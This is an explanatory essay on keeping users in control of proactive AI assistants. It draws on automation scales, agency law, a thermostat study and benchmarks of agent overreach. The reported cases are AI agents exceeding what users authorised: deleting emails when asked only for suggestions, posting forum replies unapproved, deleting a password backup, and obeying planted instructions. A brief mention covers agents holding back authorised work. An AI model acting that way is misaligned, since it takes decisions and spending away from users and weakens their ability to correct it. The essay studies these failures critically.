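# Keeping users in control of systems that act on their own initiative

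## What proactive systems do and what users want from them

A proactive system is a computer system that decides whether and when to act for its user without a specific command. A modest example is a navigation app that suggests a new route before the driver reaches a traffic jam. An AI assistant that reads incoming mail, spots a problem and starts to fix it goes much further. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built and studied such systems since the 1990s. In the autumn of 2026, several large companies released them to the general public as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as mail, files, a browser or payments. Designers must decide how much a proactive system may do before it consults its user.

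### Proactive, reactive, automatic and autonomous systems

Most software is reactive. A search engine, for instance, does nothing until somebody types a query. This keeps the user in direct control, but it also means the user has to notice that there is something to ask for. Lee (2026) argues in *Proactive Computing* that this becomes a limitation when help has to come before the user has recognised the need.

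An automatic system follows a fixed rule and needs no new command to act. An alarm clock rings at seven because its owner decided both whether and when it would ring. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that people call simple reminders and recommendations "proactive", although these work quite differently from systems that anticipate a user's goals and act on them. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees is automatic, but one that learns the household's habits, infers that everybody has left and turns the heating down is proactive, because it makes a decision that nobody made for it in advance.

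*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) distinguishes autonomy, the ability to act without supervision, from proactivity, which is deciding whether and when to act unprompted. A coding agent that is told to fix a bug and works on it alone for two hours is autonomous but not proactive. If an assistant notices the bug on its own and only tells the developer, it is being proactive with almost no autonomy. Users have the most difficulty keeping control of a system with both properties, because it decides when to act and then does the work unsupervised.

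### A cancelled flight

Suppose an assistant has access to its user's mail, calendar and payment card. At 14:05 the airline writes that it has cancelled the user's 18:10 flight to Lisbon. The user is in a meeting until 15:30 and has another in Lisbon at 09:00 the next morning. A flight at 20:45 still has a few seats, and the assistant could book one.

When a flight is cancelled, a proactive system can stay silent and leave the user to find the airline's email. It can notify the user, with no answer needed, that the flight is cancelled and there are seats at 20:45. It can ask a clarifying question to get a missing fact ("Do you still need to be in Lisbon tonight?"), or ask for confirmation, which is the user's yes or no to one proposed action before the system carries it out ("Book the 20:45 for €210?"). Or it can act without asking and buy the ticket.

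A proactive system can also choose to stay silent. Bui and Evangelopoulos, who build on Eric Horvitz's 1999 rule of weighing the benefit of acting against the disruption of interrupting, give coding agents four options: notify, question, draft and stay silent. The options don't include acting outright, so the most their ideal agent does unasked is prepare a draft. They also reviewed the public documentation of five deployed coding agents and found none that described silence as an explicit option or any meaningful estimate of how much an interruption disrupts the developer. A product may do more than its documentation describes, but a user who hears nothing from such a tool can't tell whether it chose to stay silent or missed the issue.

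### The ten levels of automation

"Ask" and "act" are coarse terms. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a finer scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale has ten levels, each dividing a decision differently between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, and applies each level to the flight.

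| Level | What the computer does | On the cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user reads the airline's email and rebooks alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every later flight with free seats |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the two that arrive before the Lisbon meeting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends the 20:45, and the user books it |
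| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It books the 20:45 after a yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It books at 14:30 unless the user has said no |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It books, then sends the new flight details |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It books, and the user learns of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It books, and may or may not mention it |
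| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It books or drops the trip without reference to the user |

An assistant at any level from 5 to 8 can book the same seat at the same fare on the same card. The levels differ only in the user's role. At level 5 the assistant books only if the user approves, whereas at level 6 it books unless the user objects in time. If the user's phone is switched off until 15:30, the level 5 assistant books nothing and may lose the seat, while the level 6 assistant buys a ticket the user doesn't know about. The veto at level 6 therefore protects users only if they see the message in time.

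At level 7 the user can object only after the assistant has acted, and whether that helps depends on the airline's refund terms. Level 8 can be expensive, though it seems only slightly different, because the user has to ask to learn what the assistant did. A user who comes out of the meeting, finds the airline's email and does not think to ask may well book a second seat on the same plane.

The scale has gaps when applied to proactive systems. It grades a decision that has already come up, and most of its levels don't specify who raised it, so an assistant at level 5 may have started looking for flights by itself or because the user told it to. No level covers asking a clarifying question. Rebooking a flight also takes several steps (reading the mail, comparing flights, paying, telling the people in Lisbon), which can be at different levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split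 a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed each stage its own level.

### Three wants that pull apart

People want few interruptions from a proactive system. In *Profoundly Proactive*, a largely admiring column on the new assistants, the investor Siegler (2026) warns that an assistant that interrupts too often will annoy its users until they switch it off. People also want the system to save them effort, including the effort of deciding what to ask for. Siegler describes newcomers who try one idea and then stall, because a tool that accepts any request gives them no obvious place to start.

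Third, users want a say in what happens. A Tom's Guide reviewer, in *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, is glad to have an assistant look for a cheaper internet contract but does not want it to sign one, and adds that a budget limits spending but does not authorise a purchase. Zargham and colleagues report that users typically prefer to keep control, starting with little proactivity and accepting more as they get used to a system. Their evidence is a 2008 paper on trust in adaptive agents, which long predates current products.

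In the flight example, each option gives up at least one of the three. If the assistant stays silent at 14:05, it doesn't disturb anyone and leaves the user the whole decision, but also all the work, and by 15:30 the seats may be gone, leaving the user nothing to decide. A notification interrupts the meeting and still leaves the work to the user. A request for confirmation reduces the work to a tap if the user trusts the assistant's choice, but a careful user will want to check whether the fare is refundable and how late the plane lands. Booking outright spares the user both the interruption and the work, but if the user decided over lunch to join the Lisbon meeting by video and told nobody, the assistant has bought an unwanted ticket.

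The conflict extends beyond flights. To have a say in a step, a user must hear about it beforehand and form a view, which takes attention and effort. A better-timed message or a clearer question reduces both, but can't eliminate either while the user still has a real say. Asking more often doesn't reliably give users more say either. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), the AI company Anthropic concedes that people learn to tap through requests when they get too many.

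One partial solution is a standing rule. The user decides in advance which kinds of action the system may always take, must always ask about or may never take. A rule such as "Always rebook me when an airline cancels" lets the user make that decision when they are less busy. But the user then has no say in individual cases, and the rule doesn't account for recent events.

### From calm technology to the assistants of 2026

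The wish for little disturbance came first. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in 1991 that computers should recede into everyday surroundings. With John Seely Brown, he later gave the name "calm technology" to devices that inform people from the edge of their attention and move to its centre only when needed. David Tennenhouse, head of research at Intel, focused more than Weiser on machines that take decisions. In 2000 he called for "proactive computing": systems that, in the words Lee quotes, "anticipate our needs and take action on our behalf". Tennenhouse expected there to be far too many computers for people to attend to each one, and wanted people to supervise them rather than operate them.

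Consumer products took another quarter of a century to start acting on their own initiative. The voice assistants of the 2010s mostly waited for a command. In September 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse, which did research overnight and presented the results as cards the next morning, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Pulse, an AI Assistant for daily updates* (2025). It might suggest restaurants for a trip or draft an agenda, but it left the next steps to the user. A year later, assistants could take those steps themselves. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate of 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. OpenAI launched its "dots" on 29 September, and Anthropic released Claude Duet in October, at first as a research preview with a waiting list.

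### What the new assistants do unasked

Once a user has connected an email account, Muse reviews the mail without being asked and reports anything important, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). It also makes suggestions from details the user mentioned only once, and keeps working on a goal after the user has closed the app, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse agent is getting closer* describes screenshots from before the launch in which Muse finds a permission slip for a school trip in a parent's mail and fills it in. Muse then notices that the trip needs a chaperone and checks that the parent is free that day. It does all this without asking, but it asks before signing the parent up and sending the confirmation email, which would commit the parent to somebody else.

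Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* reports that Muse completes "low-risk" tasks without approval but by default asks before it sends an email or buys something. Meta requires approval for every purchase, but users can let Muse do other tasks without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts.

OpenAI sets clearer limits on what its dots can do without a prompt. A dot can look through connected sources for useful news before anyone asks, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to the company's help page, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the dot can read and save private notes in this mode, but its research tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. Users cannot lift these restrictions in their settings. Dots are also automatic,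 in the way an alarm clock is, because they run checks on a schedule, and autonomous because they operate a browser and a cloud computer during assigned tasks. OpenAI applies different rules to proactive, automatic and autonomous behavior.

The read-only limit applies while a dot is looking for information. When the dot acts on what it finds, its ordinary rules for action apply, and OpenAI has been working to make it ask for permission less often. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the announcement of a wider release in December 2026, describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The same announcement advertises that dots have become less likely to request a permission the user has already given.

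Duet monitors connected accounts and completes tasks while its user is away. Help Net Security reports that it asks before making payments, deleting information or sending messages that may be sensitive, and that each payment needs its own approval. A few actions, including trading securities and moving money between bank accounts, are off limits even if the user approves them.

These are the companies' own accounts of how their products should behave, and Meta says in a post quoted by Engadget that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". If the products work as described, all three would handle the cancelled flight in much the same way. Each could find the airline's email and compare later flights against the calendar, and would then stop at level 5, with a ticket ready for the user to approve. They would differ on smaller steps, such as telling the people in Lisbon about the late arrival.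 Muse could send that message under a lasting permission, and Duet might send it unasked if its checks found nothing sensitive in it. A dot's behavior would depend largely on the custom rules its user had set.

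## Why acting without asking can miss what the user wants

An assistant has good reason to wait for approval before it buys a ticket. It may be wrong about what the user wants, and even if it is right, it may not have permission to spend the money. Better technology can make wrong guesses rarer, but it doesn't give the assistant permission.

### The argument from inference

A proactive system has no command to follow, so it has to infer what the user wants from data such as past choices, messages, calendar entries and sensor readings. The flight assistant has the airline's email and the user's calendar, and it may also have a record of two earlier trips on which the user rebooked a cancelled flight within an hour.

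The same past behavior can fit several intentions. A user who twice rushed to rebook a trip may always want the next available seat. But if both trips were to family weddings, those rebookings are a poor guide to what the user wants when the trip is for a business meeting they could join by video.

The facts that would show what the user wants are often not recorded anywhere. Suppose the user heard a strike warning on the radio and decided to take the train, but has not yet cancelled the flight. Their email, calendar and travel history look the same as if they still meant to fly.

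What users want can also change, and the records of their past behavior may all predate the change. Someone who took late flights last year may have a baby at home this year, or may have decided in a meeting this afternoon that the Lisbon project isn't worth another short night.

A system that acts on inferences about its user will sometimes do something the user doesn't want, and it can't always detect when. Suppose, to use an invented number, that on 90 of every 100 afternoons that look the same in an assistant's data, the user wants a ticket for the 20:45. An assistant that books every time buys ten unwanted tickets. It may be able to predict about how many will be unwanted, but not which ones. An assistant that never books or asks does worse, because it leaves the user without a wanted seat on 90 afternoons. Asking can separate the two groups because the user's answer adds information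 that the data lacked.

None of this shows that acting without asking usually goes wrong, or that its harms outweigh its benefits. The premise most open to doubt is that the system lacks relevant facts. How often missing facts would change what the system should do is an empirical question, and fewer facts are missing when people connect their mail, messages and location to an assistant.

### A thermostat that misread its household

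In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) studied people living with the Nest, an early proactive product. The Nest went on sale in October 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It took about a week to build a heating and cooling schedule from people's adjustments, and then kept revising it. It switched to an energy-saving "away" temperature when its motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households during 2012, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

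One man was content with his Nest thermostat in February but was thinking of removing it by August. His family had turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather. The Nest treated this as a daily preference and adjusted the schedule to match. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. The thermostat could record the new setting and the time, but not whether the change was for a guest or reflected a lasting change in the family's preferences.

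The motion sensor had a similar problem, because two hours without movement can mean an empty house or somebody working at a desk. One participant was working at home when the thermostat switched to "away" and the temperature rose to about 80°F (27°C). He turned the function off, but still walked past the device once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy because the device didn't switch to "away" when they left.

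Nine participants said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, while eight said its learning worked badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. The participants were mostly technically skilled men who could afford a $249 thermostat, and the researchers found some of them through their public posts about it. Because of this sample, the study is better evidence of how misreadings happen than of how often they happen.

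The first Nest was also crude, learning its schedule only from changes to the controls. Yang and Newman accept that a better model could have included guests, humidity and activity in the house. But they argue that even with more data and better models, a system can't always tell what people want, because some behaviour is unpredictable, some preferences change, and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They follow the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had identified interactive machines' limited access to their users' actions and circumstances as a basic problem. Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark an adjustment as an exception that the system should not learn from. That would have dealt with the daughter's visit, though they admit that people may not know at the time that they are making an exception.

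### The argument from permission

An agent can correctly guess what a user wants and still lack permission to do it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the archived messages were unimportant and the deleted ones were promotions. The agent was right about the messages, but she had asked only for suggestions and had kept the decision for herself.

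Emily's agent lacked what the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, calls "actual authority." Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, a representative has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe that the principal, the person they represent, wants them to take that action, and if that belief accords with the principal's "manifestations" to them, meaning what the principal has said or done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), part of a free online law textbook, tells students to check both whether the belief is reasonable and whether it is based on those manifestations.

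To meet this definition, an assistant must believe that the user wants it to act, not just that the user wants the result. A user may want to reach Lisbon tonight and still want to choose the flight. The belief must also rest on something the user conveyed to the assistant. If the user writes to a colleague, "I'll have to find a later flight", the assistant has good evidence of what the user wants, but the user hasn't told it to do anything.

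Authority can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. Under the Restatement, it ends when the representative should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. Permission to rebook that a user gave during a busy month of travel may not cover a trip a year later.

The Restatement's definition covers persons and acts with legal consequences, so it applies to software only by analogy. The analogy is useful because it separates being able to do something, knowing that somebody would like it done, and having permission to do it. An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows how easily an agent can act without permission. The Information reported, based on internal communications and an incident report, that a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question on an internal forum. The agent did the analysis and then posted a reply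 without the engineer's approval.

According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the agent's advice, and for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could access systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, and a spokesperson said that nobody had misused any user data. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes the advice as inaccurate. But the engineer had asked for an analysis, not a reply, so the agent would have overstepped even if its advice had been excellent and the engineer had been glad to see a colleague helped.

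Permission can change what an act is even when every physical detail stays the same. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, quoted in Simons's *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, writes that "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party." It is harder to say whether a correct guess counts for anything without permission. Philosophers call the consent a person would have given if asked hypothetical consent. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* defends its moral significance against general objections. It distinguishes nonalienation, which is roughly a person's life fitting what they care about, from sovereignty, which is having the final say. An assistant that buys exactly the ticket its user would have chosen, without asking, does well by nonalienation, so a correct guess is better than a wrong one, but the assistant still takes the final say away from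 the user.

### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents exceed their permission, whether or not any damage follows. They collected 44 real cases of overreach from social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case they wrote what they call an authorisation contract, with three parts:

- the user's instruction;
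- the criteria for completing the task;
- the specific actions that the source case identified as going too far.

A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and counts as overreach if the agent takes at least one of the listed actions. The two judgments are independent. In one task, the user lets an agent consult a forum about a programming error but does not authorise it to post. An agent that publishes sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix has both completed the task and overreached.

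The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The settings range from travel and shopping to healthcare and law. Some pressures resemble the premises of the argument from inference: an instruction with two plausible readings, an expired instruction that still seems to apply, or an item that seems to belong to the task but falls just outside it. In 118 of the tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a planted document containing instructions to do something the user hasn't authorised.

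The agents worked in a simulated environment where they were able to take the forbidden action but could always finish the task without it. A simulated user replied when an agent contacted it and refused any proposal that went too far. The researchers tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Each of the 24 configurations ran every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs.

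Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs, ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. They overreached about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as in runs where they didn't (about 20%), and the correlation between completion and overreach across the 24 configurations was zero. A user therefore can't tell from a finished task whether the agent kept to its permission.

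In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). The malicious tasks all used planted text, so other kinds of manipulation might cause more overreach. Even so, protecting agents against attackers would leave much of the overreach in place. More than a third of all the overreach occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a test for damage alone would have missed it.

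Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association persisted after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, but it doesn't prove that asking caused the difference. The simulated user was always available, never tired, and always refused a forbidden proposal. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent asked at all, it asked too late, after its first forbidden action.

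An agent that didn't overreach on one run of a task could still do so on the next. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration.

The design of Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what the user authorised. They started from cases in which an agent had already overreached and put a comparable temptation into every task, whereas many everyday requests contain none. About 41% of the tasks include a malicious instruction, probably a far higher share than in an ordinary user's work. The simulated environment also left out the access controls and compulsory confirmations that many products have. These differences would all tend to push the figure above the everyday rate.

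Other features of *AuthorizationBench* could make its measured rate of overreach lower than the rate in real use. The judges counted only the actions on each task's list, so they missed any other overreach. Each run lasted at most five minutes, too short to show what happens when an agent works for days. The result is best read as the rate at which agents fail a test built around known weaknesses. The test also covers only overreach, as *DelegationBench* (2026) points out, citing other studies in which models often held back work that the user had authorised.

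### Overeager coding agents

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested programming agents on harmless requests with no attacker involved. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products the researchers tested deleted the backup.

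The full benchmark has 500 scenarios, and the researchers did about 7,500 runs with the four products and six underlying models, though not in every combination. Each scenario contains traps, which are forbidden actions that fixed rules can detect in the record of the run. The researchers kept a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without taking a forbidden action and if a scripted cautious agent took fewer of them than a scripted overeager one. Because every scenario contains an opportunity to overreach, as in AuthorizationBench, the results don't show how often agents overreach in everyday use.

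Qu and colleagues also tested what happens when the user spells out the limits. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one stated what the user had agreed to. When Claude Code ran the model GLM-4.6, it overreached in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. With two other models, removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%. Agents did worse when they had to infer the limits of a task than when they could read them, which is consistent with the argument from inference.

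The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers had picked those 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied the wording, files and other features at random, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

Differences between products were larger. On the three models that all four products ran, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands, which the researchers describe as asking before it continues, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, though its figures leave out runs that timed out.

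The products differ in more than how often they ask, so the comparison doesn't show that asking solves the problem. AuthorizationBench also included OpenHands and found almost no advantage, with 18.1% overreach against 19.6% and 19.7% in the other two harnesses. The studies used different tasks and models, so neither refutes the other, but the very low OpenHands figures may not carry over to other work.

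The published rates are probably also somewhat high. When people rechecked a sample of 50 runs, they confirmed only 76% of the cases the rules had flagged. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was among the most frequent sources of overreach in most of the results.

### Three objections

Defenders of acting without asking are partly right that better models will guess better, and that a thermostat from 2011 is a poor guide to them. An assistant that reads the household's messages might have found out about the daughter's visit and kept it out of the schedule. But it still couldn't have known about a train journey its user hadn't mentioned to anyone.

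More reasoning also doesn't reliably keep an agent within its permission. In AuthorizationBench, the overall rate of overreach was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more reasoning, from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. These figures compare settings of the same models, so they don't rule out large gains in later ones. A better model might also get better at recognising when the traces leave a question open. It would then ask fewer needless questions, but it would still have to ask some, and it would still need the user's permission however accurate it became.

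Another objection is that users often don't know what they want, so the system has no settled wish to miss and asking is of little use. The thermostat study offers some support for this. Many participants had bought the Nest to save energy but then adjusted it for comfort, and several said comfort mattered more to them. A schedule learned from their adjustments favored comfort over saving energy, and asking them for their ideal temperature might not have produced a useful answer.

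People often form a preference by making a choice, and a system that acts first takes away that chance. One of Yang and Newman's participants checked his records and saw that the air conditioning was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the temperature by one degree, which cut the running time to six or seven hours, and he accepted the discomfort because it was his "conscious decision". He might well have resented the same change if the thermostat had made it without asking. This is only one man's account, but it suggests that a system could help an undecided user by showing the facts and a few options and leaving the choice open. There is still a case against demanding a yes or no from somebody who hasn't yet thought about the matter.

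Good human assistants often act without being asked, and their employers are grateful. An assistant who has worked for somebody for ten years may rebook a flight without checking first. But that assistant usually knows far more than their employer's emails and calendar show. They may have heard a remark about a strike at breakfast, and they can interrupt a meeting to ask if something seems odd. An AI assistant with access to mail and a calendar has much less information for making the same decision.

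The law also lets human assistants act without permission for every step. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) sets out the Restatement's rule that authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the representative reasonably understands them. A driver whose employer sends him across the country with a package may buy petrol on the way, and an auctioneer may accept bids. But in a 2018 case, the court held that an attorney who handled a client's tax and estate planning had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form.

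This implied authority comes from an objective the principal has set, and a proactive system often acts before its user has set one. If the user had said at noon, "Make sure I'm in Lisbon for the nine o'clock meeting," that request might well cover buying a replacement ticket, provided the fare was reasonable. But a user who has only connected a mailbox and a calendar hasn't set any objective that could imply permission to buy a ticket.

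## What it means for a user to be in control

A user can give an agent permission to act and still be unable to influence what happens next. If a user tells an assistant to rebook any cancelled flight, and it buys a ticket to the wrong airport while the user is asleep, the user cannot intervene until morning. People use "control" to mean several things, and a product can provide one of them without the others.

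### Nominal, felt and effective control

A user has nominal control when the product offers a way to intervene, such as a stop button, a settings page or an approval prompt. Felt control is the user's sense of being in charge. Effective control is the user's actual power to change what happens.

At level 6 of the automation scale, a user whose phone is off has a nominal veto but no effective control. Felt control can also be greater or less than the control a user actually has. A user who has switched on "ask before purchases" may feel safe, although the setting doesn't cover the fee for changing an existing ticket. Another user may feel little control over an assistant that waits for an answer at every important step.

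Felt control is the easiest of these to measure because researchers can ask users about it. But in one experiment, people rated their control about equally under three different permission designs, so ratings alone may not show how much a design lets its users do.

Control is also always over something specific. The man who told Yang and Newman that he had lost control of his thermostat had lost control of its schedule, but he could still change the temperature whenever he liked.

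### Four conditions for effective control

A user has effective control over an action only if all of these conditions hold:

- the user knows what the system is about to do, or what it has done;
- the user knows this in time for it to matter;
- the user can change what happens, by stopping the action, altering it or undoing it;
- the user can do so at a bearable cost in time, attention and money.

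Doing well on one condition doesn't make up for failing another. For example, if a booking is fully refundable only for the first 24 hours, a traveller who discovers it after that can't get the full refund.

How early the user needs to hear about an action depends on the action. If a ticket is refundable, a notification an hour after the purchase may be early enough, but the user needs to hear about an email to a client before the assistant sends it. The user must also know the facts that would change their mind, such as whether the fare is refundable.

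The time and effort it takes to stay in control are easy to overlook because each message seems to require so little. But if one request takes ten seconds to read, 200 take more than half an hour. Refusing can take effort too. If turning down the 20:45 flight means searching for another from the back of a taxi, some people will accept it even though they don't much want it.

Designers met these problems long before current agents existed. *An Architecture for Interactive Context-Aware Applications* (2007) describes three usability problems in many context-aware applications, which adapt to circumstances such as the user's location: they drew inferences without telling users the underlying assumptions, gave no feedback to explain why something had or hadn't worked, and gave users no control. Researchers at a 2026 workshop had similar concerns about proactive agents. In *Report on The 1st Workshop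 on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) write that users need ways to understand, correct, suppress or redirect what an agent does on its own initiative. They also want researchers to measure the mental effort that agents demand, which is part of the burden of staying in control.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have also studied control, starting with weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

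They adapted both from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in need of help outside, and can't make himself leave the house, recognises a strong reason to act but can't respond to it.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and human reasons. This means it would have behaved differently if those facts or reasons had been different, so doing the right thing on one occasion isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

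Suppose a user wants to be in Lisbon tonight, and an assistant buys them the 20:45 ticket. This is the right action, but the assistant tracked the user's reasons only if it would not have bought the ticket had the user decided to join by video instead. Otherwise, it was right by luck. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

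Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everybody means well.

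The person can satisfy the condition well before the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the idea that control always requires somebody close to the action in space and time. A decision made in advance can be enough, as long as the person who makes it understands the system and the system keeps responding to the right reasons.

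### From weapons and vehicles to a personal assistant

The reasons that matter for weapons and vehicles are largely public. A weapon should respond to the laws of war, and a self-driving car to the rules of the road, possibly ignoring its driver's personal interpretation of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, work out the tracking condition for cars that switch between a human driver and an automated mode. Much of what a personal assistant has to track is its user's private preferences. It should respond to one user's dislike of early flights and another's refusal to use a certain airline. Other people's interests still count, because an assistant that writes to a colleague affects the colleague too.

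The tracing condition has to change even more, because any suitable person in the chain can satisfy it, including a designer. If an engineer at the company understands the assistant and accepts responsibility for it, the assistant could meet both conditions while its user understands nothing and can stop nothing. That may be enough to hold somebody to account, but it doesn't put the user in control. For a personal assistant, the conditions have to apply to the user's own reasons and understanding of what they have delegated. The company remains answerable for defects that the user couldn't have known about.

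Armies can train commanders and states can license drivers, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend both kinds of measure. But people may install an assistant in a few minutes and connect it to their email the same evening, so the product itself has to include an explanation of what it can do.

Neither tracking nor tracing accounts for the time and effort that control takes. A commander can reasonably spend an hour deciding whether to attack, but nobody will spend an hour deciding whether to archive a newsletter. Because an assistant takes very many actions, most of them small, the fourth condition of effective control is far more important for assistants than for weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to protect human control wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake. That includes an assistant that reads private mail, but probably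 not one that picks a restaurant.

### Four test cases

A user who clicks yes to 200 confirmation requests without reading them has only nominal control. The user doesn't know what the requests were about, and finding out would have taken too much effort. The answers don't reflect the user's reasons either, since the user would also have clicked yes to deleting the family photographs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a similar example from the weapons debate and don't count it as control. In their example, an operator pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

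The user could have read any one of the requests and chose not to, which matters in deciding who is to blame. But if the company designed its product to send 200 requests, much of the responsibility is the company's.

A user who can stop a system but never learns that it is acting isn't in control. The stop button may work and be easy to press, but the user has no reason to press it. This user may well feel more in control than most, because nothing has suggested otherwise. A notification could easily fix this if it came early enough. A log is a weaker remedy because the user would have to think of opening it.

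People can reasonably disagree about whether a user who hands over everything is in control. Suppose she tells an assistant to manage her travel, money and correspondence for a year without consulting her, and she understands what this involves. One view is that she is in control, because she made an informed decision and accepts responsibility for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. On this view, requiring her to approve each payment would override a choice she was entitled to make.

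The opposing answer is that she gave up control when she made that decision. People who toss a coin are responsible for the result, but they don't control which side it lands on. In month seven, she won't know what the assistant is doing, and her circumstances may have changed. She also may not have foreseen all that "everything" would include.

If she can end the arrangement at any time, and would hear about anything likely to make her want to, she controls it, though not each payment. If she can't end it, or hears nothing all year, she controlled only the original decision.

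The hardest case is a system that always correctly guesses what its user wants but that the user cannot refuse. Fischer and Ravizza's theory offers some support for the view that this user is in control. They ask whether the process behind an action would respond to different reasons, not whether the person could have brought about a different outcome. The system passes that test because its actions would change if the user's wishes changed. A refuse button would not improve the results, since the user would never have a reason to press it.

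Those who disagree can point out that the system makes every decision, however well its decisions suit the user. The user lacks sovereignty in Enoch's sense, the final say. The case is also coherent only if the user never wants to refuse something simply in order to decide for themselves, or if the system ignores that wish. Otherwise, a system that always guessed right would have to hold back, and the user could then refuse after all.

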